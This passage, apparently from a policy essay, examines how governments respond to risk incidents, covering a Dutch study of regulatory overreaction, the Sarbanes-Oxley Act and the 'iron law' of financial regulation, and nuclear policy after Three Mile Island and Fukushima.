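| Media attention | None | No |
| Pressure on government | Strong lobbying for action; people at risk unable to cope by themselves | Yes |
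| The official's own position | Going along with calls for action; premature promises; no way to take them back without losing face | Yes |
| Safeguards for careful decisions | Time pressure; a culture of blame; a narrow focus on one risk | Yes |

All six overreactions shared three of these factors: a known remedy, a strong lobby and people who could not protect themselves. On average, the factors encouraging the reflex outnumbered those restraining it by more than two to one in the overreactions, while the two were roughly balanced in the other cases. The restraining factors were about as numerous in both groups, so the overreactions differed mainly in that officials faced more pressure.

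Neither the size of the risk nor the amount of media attention separated the overreactions from the other cases. Most of the overreactions involved a serious harm and heavy coverage, but so did many of the other cases. In 2011, for example, a gunman killed six people with legally owned weapons at a shopping centre in Alphen aan den Rijn. The shooting received enormous coverage, and the justice minister proposed seven changes to gun licensing. One would have banned part of the sport of shooting, but the minister dropped it after talks with the national shooting association. The study counts this response as adequately weighed. Twelve of the 43 factors pointed the opposite way from what theory predicted, though none of these results was significant. For example, risks that people expected to shrink by themselves were more common among the overreactions.

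### Rail signals, a wind turbine and gassed containers

The effect of an early promise is clearest in two fatal accidents. By late 2011 the Dutch government had equipped only the most dangerous rail signals with a system that stops trains from passing them on red, and it had no plans to extend the system. On 21 April 2012 two trains collided head-on in Amsterdam, killing one passenger and injuring 117 people. Unions and rail companies pressed for wider use of the system, and within two weeks the minister promised to install it wherever a risk analysis supported it. In December 2013 the government approved installing it at about 2,800 more signals for about €112 million, or €40,000 each. It did not tell parliament what benefit it expected or why it had changed its position since 2011. A parliamentary committee had recommended investing in a newer European system instead.

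Eighteen months after the train crash, two mechanics died in a fire during maintenance on a wind turbine at Ooltgensplaat. Broadcasters covered the fire live, experts called for better training and fire safety, and members of parliament asked why there were no emergency plans for turbines. The ministers promised nothing and said they would wait for the official investigations. They also pointed out that the companies were responsible for safety too. The other parties accepted this.

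Both cases involved a lobby, dramatic footage and a known way to reduce the risk, so the ministers' early behaviour is a plausible reason for the different outcomes. But the minister who promised more rail signals may also have faced a demand that was harder to resist, because train passengers are numerous and cannot protect themselves from a missed signal, while turbine mechanics are a small group of paid professionals.

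The verdict on the rail signals is also less certain than the study's final count suggests. In their case files of October 2014, Pröpper and colleagues wrote that it was not yet known whether the response was an overreaction, because it would take years to learn whether fewer trains passed red signals. Six weeks later they listed it as an overreaction. Their final report describes the thin reasoning behind the decision but gives no evidence of a bad result.

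Acting without much analysis can also work. Shippers fumigate sea containers with pesticides, and the gas can harm the people who unload them. A member of parliament raised the danger in 1999, but the minister saw too few incidents to justify a change. Journalists kept covering the subject. In 2007 inspectors found 1,300 toxic mattresses from China, and two workers fell ill after opening a container. In 2008 parliament therefore demanded 1,000 inspections a year, although nobody knew how large the risk was or what the inspections would cost.

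The inspections turned out to have fairly small downsides. While they ran, the share of companies following the safety rules rose from 16% to 40%, and the government ended the programme in 2011 after meeting its targets. Some of that rise may have come from the publicity, since there was no comparison group, and better compliance does not show how many illnesses the inspections prevented. But even if the inspections had been a mistake, they would have done little harm, because they enforced existing rules and the government could stop them at any time.

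### How far to trust the findings

The study counts a response as an overreaction only if it was poorly weighed, so the link between overreaction and weak decision safeguards is partly built into the definition. Only one of the other 17 cases, the container case, was also poorly weighed, so comparing them with the six overreactions is close to comparing careful decisions with careless ones. As one would expect, officials who decided carelessly also felt rushed and focused narrowly on one risk. The results for lobbying and premature promises are more informative, because an official can face a lobby, or even make a promise, and still examine the options properly.

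A second problem is that Pröpper and colleagues treat decisions not to act as "by definition" not overreactions, so anything that prompts a government to act at all can look like a cause of overreaction. This may be partly why a known remedy and a strong lobby feature in all six. The definition also hides underreaction. About 80 people drown in the Netherlands each year, and lifeguards asked the government to make supervision compulsory at open-water swimming sites. The minister declined, citing research that found the benefits too small for the cost. That may have been correct, but the case would have been classified the same way even if supervision would have saved many lives.

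The study seems to support the common-sense view that careless decisions turn out worse. If the six bad results had fallen at random among the 23 cases, the chance of all six landing among the seven poorly weighed decisions would be about 1 in 14,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the scoring could have produced the same pattern, because the same researchers judged both how well officials had weighed each decision and how it turned out. Someone who knows that a measure failed may find it easier to spot what officials overlooked.

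Chance is a bigger concern for the individual factors. With 43 tests at the usual 5% level, about two would be significant even if none of the factors had any effect. Nine were, so chance probably does not explain the whole list, but it could explain some of the entries. The factors also overlap. For example, an official who made no promise cannot lose face by breaking one, so those two results are hardly independent.

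With only six overreactions, the study could easily miss a real effect of media attention or the size of the risk. Pröpper and colleagues also point out that they noticed these cases because the risks were large enough, and the coverage heavy enough, to attract attention. Media coverage may strongly influence which risks reach a minister but have much less influence on what the minister does next. Testing this would require small incidents that never reached the political agenda, and the study had none. The researchers present it as a way of developing a theory for others to test later on more cases.

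### How common the reflex is, and what citizens accept

The six overreactions make up 26% of the sample, but the sample was not random, so this figure does not estimate how often governments overreact. An earlier study for the programme, by Remco Roos in 2011, gives better evidence of that. According to Pröpper and colleagues' summary, many incidents received media attention, but politicians took up only a small share of them, and only some of those led to an overreaction. The reflex therefore seems to be the exception, at least among incidents that make the news, though it can still be expensive, as it was with the legionella rules.

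Officials may also have more room to resist than they think. Michel van Eeten and Frederic Bouder found that politicians underestimate what citizens will accept, and several of the calmer cases fit this finding. The town of Wijchen wanted to build houses above a high-pressure gas pipeline and judged the added risk to be very small. It told buyers about the pipeline and let them decide for themselves. In 2011 a storm killed five people at Pukkelpop, a Belgian music festival. The Dutch media immediately asked what the authorities should have done. Belgian officials and journalists instead stressed that nobody could have predicted the storm and praised festival-goers for helping one another, and the Belgian authorities made no hasty promises.

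People are unusually willing to tolerate risks they chose, as the buyers in Wijchen did, or risks nobody caused, such as the storm. Both cases are therefore weaker evidence about risks that a company or public body imposes on people without asking, as happened to the visitors at the flower show.

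## Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002

Enron was a Texas energy-trading company that collapsed in late 2001. Its executives had hidden much of its debt, so its shareholders had not agreed to the risk they were running. By the end of July 2002, Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which changed how companies listed on US stock exchanges keep and check their accounts. Critics made the Act a standard American example of a law written in a panic, but Congress has left most of it in place, and researchers have had two decades to study its effects.

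### From scandal to statute

In October 2001 Enron began to admit that its reported profits were wrong, and in December it filed for bankruptcy. It had moved debts off its books into partnerships that its own executives helped to run. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

The Republican-controlled House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill in April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. Democrats, who held the Senate by one vote, wanted a stricter bill, but it stalled in committee. Paul Sarbanes, the committee's chairman, broke the deadlock in June by winning over Michael Enzi, the Senate's only accountant. Sarbanes agreed that up to two accountants could sit on a new board overseeing auditors, and the committee approved the bill by 17 votes to 4.

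A week later WorldCom, a large telephone company, revealed that it had hidden $3.8 billion in costs. Share prices were already falling steeply, and by late July the S&P 500 index had lost more than a third of its value in a year. In a Gallup poll, only 20% of Americans said they had confidence in big business, down from 28% in 2001. With elections due in November, Republican leaders who had been delaying the Senate bill began to speed it up. On 25 July the final version passed the House by 423 votes to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.

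The committee had settled most of the Senate bill before WorldCom's admission, so the July panic explains the bill's quick passage and lopsided votes better than it explains its contents.

### What the Act requires

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect audit firms, which had largely policed themselves. It lengthened prison terms for fraud and made chief executives and finance chiefs personally certify their companies' accounts. It allows only independent directors to sit on a company's audit committee, the part of the board that oversees the auditor. It also bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and bars companies from lending money to their executives.

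The most expensive duty comes from section 404, which concerns internal controls, the checks that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. One such control is a rule that the employee who approves a payment can't also record it. Managers have to test these controls every year and report any serious weakness. At larger companies, an outside auditor, who already checks whether the year's figures are right, must also test whether the controls would probably catch a serious mistake.

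### Old proposals and a new scandal

The best-known attack on the Act came from Yale law professor Roberta Romano (2005) in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*. She argues that Congress adopted ready-made proposals that had little to do with Enron's failure, and concentrates on four of them: independent audit committees, the consulting ban, the loan ban and executive certification.

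The consulting ban has the clearest history. Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), spent years trying to stop auditors from selling other services but had to settle for a partial ban in 2000. Less than two years later, Levitt and a former SEC colleague advised the Democrats who wrote the Senate bill. In Kuran and Sunstein's terms, Levitt was an availability entrepreneur, because Enron gave his old cause a vivid example.

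Legislators paid little attention to most of these provisions. Of the 53 senators who spoke on the bill, 23 discussed criminal penalties, but only eight mentioned audit committees and six mentioned executive loans. No one raised either subject in the House debates. The Senate added the ban on loans on the floor without debate, replacing a requirement to disclose them.

Romano reviewed research on whether such measures work. Of 16 studies of audit committees, ten found that full independence did not improve company performance or the honesty of accounts, and one had inconsistent results. The other five found a benefit, but Romano considers three of them unreliable. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee mattered more, yet the Act only requires companies to disclose whether they have one. Romano also concluded that buying consulting from an auditor did not make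 audits worse. Only two studies examined certification, and their results conflicted.

This is a fair challenge to the four measures, but it is weaker as a charge against Congress in 2002 because, as Romano acknowledges, much of the research did not exist yet. Legislators ignored enough evidence to justify caution about audit committees and consulting, but they could not have consulted later studies of the other two measures. A proposal also isn't bad just because it predates the scandal. The EPA was drafting a waste law before Love Canal made headlines, and critics have at least had time to find the faults in an old proposal.

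Romano's cost figures largely concern section 404, which is not the article's main target. In one survey, companies with more than $5 billion in revenue expected to spend an average of $2.9 million on outside help, software and extra audit fees. Companies with less than $25 million in revenue expected to spend an average of $222,200, which is at least 15 times as large a share of their revenue. Only ten of these small companies replied, and the answers may include one-off costs of setting up the controls. Still, small companies plausibly bore a heavier burden, since some of the work costs about the same whatever the company's size.

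### The "iron law"

Romano later turned this criticism into a general theory, the "iron law", which *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (Romano, 2014) sets out in four parts. Congress passes major financial laws in a crisis, when it knows little about what went wrong. It therefore adopts existing proposals that often fit the problem badly. Financial markets then change in unforeseen ways, which exposes further flaws. Finally, the laws are hard to repeal because a bill must pass through so many stages in Congress.

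Businesses can also come to like a rule they once opposed. Large banks can spread the cost of compliance over more customers than small ones can, and newcomers must pay it before they earn anything. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, said that burdensome regulation "acts as a bit of a moat around our business".

Romano's main recent example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis of 2008. It tightened supervision of large banks, restricted their trading with their own money and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It also required companies to disclose whether they used minerals from conflict zones, a requirement unrelated to the crisis. Congress left much of the detail to regulators, who had to write 398 sets of rules. Four years later, they had finished about half and still had to propose another quarter.

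### Testing the iron law

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested parts of the theory on 25 important banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Romano classified ten of them as crisis-driven because Congress passed them during one of three banking crises or within two years afterwards. The sample does not include the Sarbanes-Oxley Act because the Act applies to companies in general.

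Congress seems to legislate more around crises. It passed at least one of these laws in 10 of the 21 crisis years, compared with 12 of the 63 other years. Romano counted words such as "shall", "must" and "prohibited" as a rough measure of how much a law restricts banks. Crisis laws averaged 1,220 of these words, compared with 339 in the others. They also had almost three times as many words such as "if" and "unless", which Romano used to measure complexity. Congress did not give regulators significantly more discretion in crisis laws, although it would be sensible to leave decisions until more is known.

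The number of restrictive words in the banking regulations themselves grew 2.5 to 6.7 times as fast in the first year or two after a crisis law as after other laws, depending on the measure. The results for whole periods are less clear.

| Period | Crisis? | Yearly growth in restrictive words | Time to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Depression and aftermath | Yes | 12.0% | 6 years |
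| 1961–1976 | No | 10.3% | 7 years |
| Savings-and-loan crisis and aftermath | Yes | 2.4% | 29 years |
| 2008 crisis and aftermath | Yes | 10.8% | 6 years |

The savings-and-loan crisis, in which more than 2,000 American lenders failed between 1984 and 1991, fits the theory badly. It is the strongest evidence that Congress legislates after crises, because it produced six of the ten laws that followed the three crises, but it is also the weakest evidence that regulation then surges, because regulation grew slowly. Regulation grew almost as fast between 1961 and 1976 as after 2008, even though the earlier period had no banking crisis and only one important banking law.

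Romano attributes the growth of the 1960s and 1970s to a long upward trend, and tests whether crises add to it. The main test is whether crisis years lie above a straight line fitted to the amount of regulation over time. But the growth of regulation accelerated, and a straight line fitted to such a curve runs below it at both ends. The Great Depression is near one end and the 2008 crisis near the other, so both could lie above the line even if crises made no difference. When Romano allowed for a curved trend, the effect of the Great Depression was no longer statistically significant. The other two crises still had a significant effect, so the finding partly holds.

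The economist Francesco Trebbi raised other problems at a Hoover Institution conference, in *Discussion of "Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?"* (Trebbi, 2024). He pointed out that three crises are very few to support an "iron law". A broader definition that includes currency and inflation crises gives 12 episodes between 1915 and 2016, but these cover almost one year in three, so it would be hard to tell which crisis a law was responding to.

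Trebbi also doubts that counting words measures how strict rules are, since a law that loosens rules can also use "shall" and "must" often. For several industries, Trebbi compared word counts with an index based on what companies spend on compliance. The two measures matched for hospitals after the 2010 health-care reform, but for oil and gas, word counts did not distinguish deregulation from new regulation. Romano replies that the two measures generally rise and fall together, and that the spending data do not go back far enough to cover the earlier crises.

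Neither measure shows whether the rules were good. Trebbi notes that a crisis can teach legislators something important about how banks fail, and that a complicated problem may need a complicated law. Romano agrees that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy. The tests therefore support only a modest version of the iron law, that crises tend to bring longer and more complex banking laws.

A companion paper by Romano, *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, looks for signs of carelessness in how Congress passed the same laws. Crisis laws often had no hearing on the bill itself, and House leaders more often restricted amendments. Large, united House majorities often passed these laws over the other party's opposition. These are reasonable warning signs, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act matches them poorly. Each party controlled one chamber, a House committee held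 seven hearings before the House passed its bill, and almost every member voted for the final version.

### Did the Act do any good?

The most thorough assessment is *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), which reviewed more than 120 studies. It found that the direct costs were substantial and fell hardest on small companies, but came down over time. They fell partly because in 2007 the new oversight board replaced its first standard for section 404 audits with one that let auditors concentrate on the riskiest areas, which it could do without Congress reopening the law.

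People who worked with the Act reported in surveys that it had improved financial reporting, and company accounts seem to have become more reliable after 2002. It is hard to know how much of this improvement the Act caused, because most listed companies came under it at about the same time, leaving few others for comparison. The collapse of Enron and Arthur Andersen may also have made companies more careful. Coates and Srinivasan concluded that the research could not settle whether the Act's total benefits exceeded its costs.

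The Act therefore seems better than its critics say and worse than its sponsors claimed. Early forecasts did not predict its later costs well, and if it had obviously failed, at least one of 120 studies would probably have shown it. But even if the Act improved accounting, its costs may still exceed its benefits.

*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), an article in the *Washington University Law Review*, criticizes scholars for treating the supposed panic behind financial laws as evidence that the laws are flawed. Romano's own list partly supports this objection, since Congress passed 15 of the 25 banking laws on it outside a crisis. Romano can answer that the iron law is only a claim that crisis laws have larger effects, so it allows for this. Even so, how Congress passed a law is only indirect evidence of how well it works, and direct evidence now exists for the Sarbanes-Oxley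 Act.

### What survived

Congress and the SEC have narrowed the Act without dismantling it. The SEC repeatedly postponed the outside audit of controls for the smallest listed companies, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted those with less than $75 million in publicly traded shares. In 2012 Congress gave most newly listed companies with less than $1 billion in revenue up to five years before they needed the audit. In 2020 the SEC also exempted many companies with revenue below $100 million. Managers at all these companies still have to assess the controls themselves.

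These exemptions removed the duty where it was most expensive relative to a company's size. They also removed an outside check from companies that tend to have weaker controls, so some of the benefit was probably lost too. The 2010 exemption was part of the Dodd-Frank Act, which shows that a law passed in response to one crisis can loosen rules adopted after an earlier one as well as add new ones.

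Congress has since weakened parts of Dodd-Frank. The law placed banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision, but in 2018 Congress raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In a review the following month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also found that weaker standards and less assertive supervision after 2018 had contributed. In July 2025 Congress cut the maximum funding of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by almost half.

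The audit oversight board came closer to being abolished. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have closed it and moved its work to the SEC. The bill was using a special procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to budget matters. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, found that abolishing the board did not qualify, and the final law, signed in July, left the board in place. In this case, the obstacles that Romano blames for keeping bad rules in force protected an institution whose value is still disputed.

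### Should crisis laws expire?

Romano wanted to let shareholders vote to opt out of the four measures in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. For future crisis laws, she proposed a sunset clause, under which a law expires on a set date unless Congress renews it. By then, legislators would know more about the crisis and how the law was working.

In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) makes a similar case for laws on new and poorly understood risks. A temporary law lets legislators act on what they know and decide again once they have learned more. Its supporters must also assemble a majority to keep it, whereas a permanent law stays in force until opponents have the votes to repeal it.

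One objection to expiry dates is that renewal can become automatic. The USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, put expiry dates on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. It kept extending the other two, along with a related power from 2004. Congress did add some safeguards along the way, so the deadlines were of some use. But no review had found the three remaining powers unnecessary when they lapsed in March 2020. They lapsed because the two chambers and the president could not agree on a bill.

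Expiry also gives well-funded opponents another opportunity to defeat a rule, perhaps after the public has stopped paying attention. Romano sees this as an advantage, because affected parties who know they will get "a second chance" may lobby less fiercely the first time. But they might equally lobby hard both times. When the taxes that funded Superfund expired in 1995, Congress took about 25 years to reinstate any of them, although the waste sites still needed cleaning up.

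Romano also suggests that if regulators cannot finish a rule before the expiry date, legislators could reasonably infer that the rule was a bad idea. But Romano says that lobbying by affected companies helped slow the Dodd-Frank rules. Such companies could therefore delay a rule and then cite the delay as evidence against it.

The usefulness of a sunset clause depends on how well Congress can tell good provisions from bad ones when the law is due to expire. Suppose a crisis law has 100 provisions, of which 70 are worth keeping. If the law were permanent, Congress might repeal three of the 30 bad ones. If it expired, Congress might renew 80% of the good ones and half of the bad ones. Expiry would then remove 12 more bad provisions than a permanent law would, but it would also remove 14 good ones. Romano tries to improve these odds by combining expiry with a fixed timetable, expert advice and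 a simplified vote. A scheduled review without automatic expiry would avoid losing good provisions by accident, but Congress could more easily ignore it.

Taub (2015), in *Regulating in the Light*, starts from the opposite worry, that reform after 2008 had been too slow. More than six years after the crisis began, the largest American banks had grown bigger and could still borrow heavily. Taub proposes holding "sunlight hearings" after a crisis to make use of political entrepreneurs' energy. Hearings can bring out facts, but legislators may not use them. Congressional committees held more than 40 hearings related to Enron, and when a few speakers hinted at research that contradicted the proposals, nobody followed up.

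## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, President Carter gave one commission the main job of explaining what had gone wrong. The United States kept nearly all its reactors running and imposed stricter rules on their owners. Germany responded to the much worse accident at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011 by closing its reactors, the last of them in 2023. Economists have since measured some of the harm from giving up nuclear power, including deaths from air pollution and cold weather.

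### A stuck valve in Pennsylvania

On 28 March 1979 the main water pumps stopped at a reactor near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. Pressure rose and a relief valve opened as designed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room indicated only whether the valve had received a signal to close. The operators assumed the valve had closed, misread another gauge as showing too much water, and turned down the emergency cooling. About half of the core melted, but the containment building held in almost all the radioactive material.

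A similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the cooling. They noticed the open valve in time, and the reactor was running at low power, so it suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged colleagues to warn other plants, but no clear warning went out.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, estimated that the two million people living nearest Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose of about 0.01 millisieverts from the accident, less than from a chest X-ray. Regulators usually assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, even at very low doses, with about a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. On that assumption, the accident would eventually cause about one death (2 million people × 0.00001 sieverts × 5% per sievert).

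Evelyn Talbott and colleagues (2003) tracked deaths until 1998 among 32,135 people who had lived within five miles of the plant. Cancer deaths were about 4% above the local rate among men and almost equal to it among women. Steve Wing and colleagues (1997) had reanalysed earlier data and found more lung cancer and leukaemia where the wind had probably carried the radiation. They argued that officials had underestimated the doses. Talbott's larger study makes a big effect unlikely, though it could not detect a few extra deaths.

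### The Kemeny Commission and INPO

Carter's commission, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported after about six months. It blamed people more than equipment, pointing to poor training, confusing control rooms and the industry's failure to learn from incidents such as the one at Davis-Besse. It also criticised the NRC for being preoccupied with licensing plants and neglecting their safety once they were running.

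The NRC held up new operating licences while it worked out its response. It then required better instruments, more operator training, redesigned control rooms and emergency plans for the surrounding area. It also stationed more of its inspectors at the plants. Most of these measures addressed something that had gone wrong at Three Mile Island.

The industry set up its own inspectorate, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant about every two years. It shares each plant's grade with company executives but not with the public. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the grades, so a bad one can cost a company money.

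INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant, but it can embarrass executives in front of their peers and their boards. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then told the owner's board how badly the company had managed the plant, and the top executives soon left.

Joseph Rees's book on INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the reason companies accepted INPO's inspections. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, so each company had reason to care how its rivals behaved. The companies also knew that the NRC could step in if INPO failed. Companies would have less reason to accept such inspections in an industry without a strong regulator, or in one where they could profit from a competitor's accident.

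### Did American plants become safer?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two a decade later. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% by 2002. Each unplanned shutdown is an occasion for something else to go wrong, so the decline is reasonable evidence of better safety. These figures don't show how much the NRC or INPO contributed, because both covered every plant and owners also earned more when their reactors ran without interruption.

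The system still missed at least one serious danger. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the site of the 1977 near miss, discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water. Neither the NRC nor INPO had caught the problem, and the NRC had let the owner postpone an inspection that would have revealed it.

### Did the accident end nuclear construction?

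New orders for American reactors had nearly stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island, though people often say the accident killed the industry. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and two in 1978. They later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects expensive.

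Utilities finished many reactors after the Three Mile Island accident, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to 112 in 1990. But the accident probably made a recovery in reactor orders less likely, and some of the new rules gave opponents a way to block plants already under construction. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and local officials refused to take part in the required emergency plan.

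Construction costs had also been rising well before 1979. Charles Komanoff (1981) found that they rose 142%, excluding inflation and interest, among reactors finished between 1971 and 1978. Jessica Lovering and colleagues (2016) found that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median cost almost three times that of earlier ones. That difference includes the effects of both the new rules and utilities slowing down projects they no longer urgently needed.

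Researchers disagree about how much of the cost increase regulation caused. The physicist Bernard Cohen (1990) argued that constantly changing rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, because builders had to tear out and redo finished work. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) broke costs down by component and activity, and attributed more than half of the rise between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as engineering and supervising workers. Regulation caused some of these expenses too, since some of the engineers and supervisors were there to satisfy the rules.

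Evidence from other countries also fits both readings. Lovering and colleagues found that costs rose much less in France than in the United States and fell in South Korea. Both countries repeatedly built similar reactors with experienced teams, which lowers costs whatever the rules, but their builders also faced fewer rule changes midway through a project. Regulation almost certainly raised American costs, but nobody has convincingly shown how much of the increase it caused.

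### Fukushima and Germany's closures

On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake off Japan sent a tsunami over the sea wall at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The flood knocked out the backup power, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but had not strengthened the plant against one. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that inquiries after disasters often find policy had not allowed enough for extreme events. Fukushima fits that pattern, so the case for stricter rules in Japan was strong.

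Germany had no comparable tsunami risk, but it had a long dispute over nuclear power. In the early 2000s a government of Social Democrats and Greens had agreed with the power companies to phase out nuclear energy by about 2021. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010. Days after the accident in Japan, it took the seven oldest reactors offline for three months. Those seven and an eighth that was already idle never ran again. By the end of June 2011 parliament had voted to close the other nine by 2022.

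The German government asked two commissions for advice. The reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power loss than Fukushima had been, and gave no technical reason to close them immediately. The ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. Merkel argued that Germany should judge the risk differently after an accident in a country as technologically advanced as Japan.

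Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power after Fukushima was less of a break with the past than it looked. The Asan Institute (2013) called it "not groundbreaking", because Merkel was restoring a policy she had dropped only a year earlier. *Closure of Nuclear Power Plants in Germany, Sweden and France (2020)* likewise traces Germany's commitment to the phase-out back to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, with Fukushima reinforcing it. The abrupt reversal was still expensive. Germany's constitutional court ruled that the power companies deserved compensation for some of their losses, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

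### What replaced the German reactors

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) give the most detailed estimate of the wider costs in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on power-plant data from 2010 to 2019, including demand, fuel prices and the output of wind and solar power. To estimate the policy's effect, they used the model to predict each plant's hourly output with the reactor closures and without them, then compared the two predictions.

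Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. Jarvis and colleagues put the cost to society at €3–8 billion a year, most of it from deaths caused by air pollution. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, adds that the result holds after accounting for faster investment in renewables.

A widely repeated figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year comes from an earlier version of the study. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reported it in 2019, along with a total cost of $12.2 billion a year. The published range is lower, so the old death count should not be paired with it. The earlier version valued the pollution at $8.7 billion, or roughly $7.9 million per death if nearly all of that was for lost lives, so such totals depend heavily on the value economists place on a life.

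A rough calculation suggests that the closures were worth their cost as insurance against a severe accident only if the closed German reactors were at least four times as dangerous as the world average. If such an accident would cost €500 billion, a few times Japan's official estimate for Fukushima, then closures costing €3–8 billion a year would have to prevent one every 63 to 167 years. With about ten reactors closed, that is one accident for every 630 to 1,670 years of reactor operation. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years, with two accidents on that scale, or one every 7,250 years. The calculation leaves out nuclear waste, but it supports the conclusion of Jarvis and colleagues that policymakers would have had to greatly overestimate the danger to think that the benefits exceeded the costs.

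The study compares the closures with keeping the reactors running, so it does not isolate the effect of Merkel's reaction to Fukushima. Some of those reactors would have closed within a few years anyway under the older agreement. Supporters of the closures also argue that giving up nuclear power created the political will to build renewables, which a model of power plants cannot fully capture. But Germany could have built the renewables and closed coal plants first. Closing reactors while coal plants kept running looks like an overreaction, because officials already knew in 2011 that coal smoke killed people.

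The policy was popular for years despite this cost. In a 2015 survey that Deschenes cites, 81% of Germans supported it. A reactor accident is easy to picture, whereas nobody can tell which deaths a particular coal plant caused. Opinion shifted after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and energy prices rose sharply. The government kept the last three reactors open a few months longer, until 15 April 2023. In a poll that month, 59% said that closing them was wrong. By then the companies were dismantling other reactors, and reopening those would have been slow and costly.

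### Cold homes in Japan

Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Two ran again from July 2012 to September 2013, but no others restarted until August 2015. Power companies burned more imported fuel, which made electricity more expensive. *The unintended effects from halting nuclear power production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021) examined whether the higher prices caused deaths by leading people to use less heating.

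The study covered 21 large Japanese cities from 2007 to 2014. Before the Fukushima accident, regional power companies got between zero and 44% of their electricity from nuclear plants, so prices rose by different amounts across regions, including 38% in the Tokyo region. A 10% price rise cut household electricity use by about 3%, with a larger response in winter than in summer.

Neidell and colleagues then compared monthly death rates with temperatures. A day below freezing raised the death rate by about 0.7% relative to mild weather, and the effect was stronger when electricity cost more. They estimated that higher prices caused 1,280 deaths in the 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Those cities held 28% of Japan's population, so the national total would be more than 4,500 if the rest of the country responded the same way.

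By comparison, Neidell and colleagues cite a projection of 130 eventual deaths from radiation and a count of 1,232 deaths linked to the evacuation. The total of 1,362 is slightly higher than the number of deaths estimated in the cities, so the claim that higher prices killed more people than the accident depends on the national extrapolation. Prices also rose by 14% in Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, so the shutdown was probably not the only reason electricity became more expensive.

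The result also held when the researchers left out the coldest regions, where many homes burn kerosene and electricity prices should matter less. The evidence that expensive electricity caused deaths is fairly good, although the exact number is uncertain.

These deaths do not show that Japan should have kept every reactor running in 2011. The owner of Fukushima Daiichi had neglected a known danger, and regulators needed to check whether other companies had done the same. But each winter of checks also carried a risk, which was a reason to restart the safest reactors sooner.

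### A measured response or a reversal?

Most governments kept their reactors after Fukushima and required improvements. Nuclear Engineering International reported that regulators in member countries of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency had imposed new requirements, which led to specific changes at plants. The accident alone therefore does not explain Germany's response.

*Policy Shock* (2017) compares how governments responded to nuclear accidents, oil spills and financial crises. Its concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk* by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017), examines how crises change regulation, though some lead to no significant change. *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, an earlier presentation on the project by Balleisen (2014), lists conditions that make a large change more likely, including a reform that officials already wanted but could not pass, a series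 of similar crises, and a feeling that the same thing could happen at home. Germany met all three, since it had an abandoned phase-out plan, people remembered Chernobyl, and Merkel compared Germany with Japan.

These conditions help predict how large a response will be, but a large response can be a good one. Balleisen also suggests questions for officials to ask after a crisis, which are more useful for judging how good the response is.

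| Question | United States after 1979 | Germany after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Did an inquiry come before the main decisions? | Mostly | No for the first eight reactors, yes for the rest |
| Did the response address the causes of the accident? | Largely, through training, control rooms and sharing lessons | Only by removing reactors, most of which faced different hazards |
| Did officials weigh the risks of the alternatives? | Only in part | They gave too little weight to deaths from coal |
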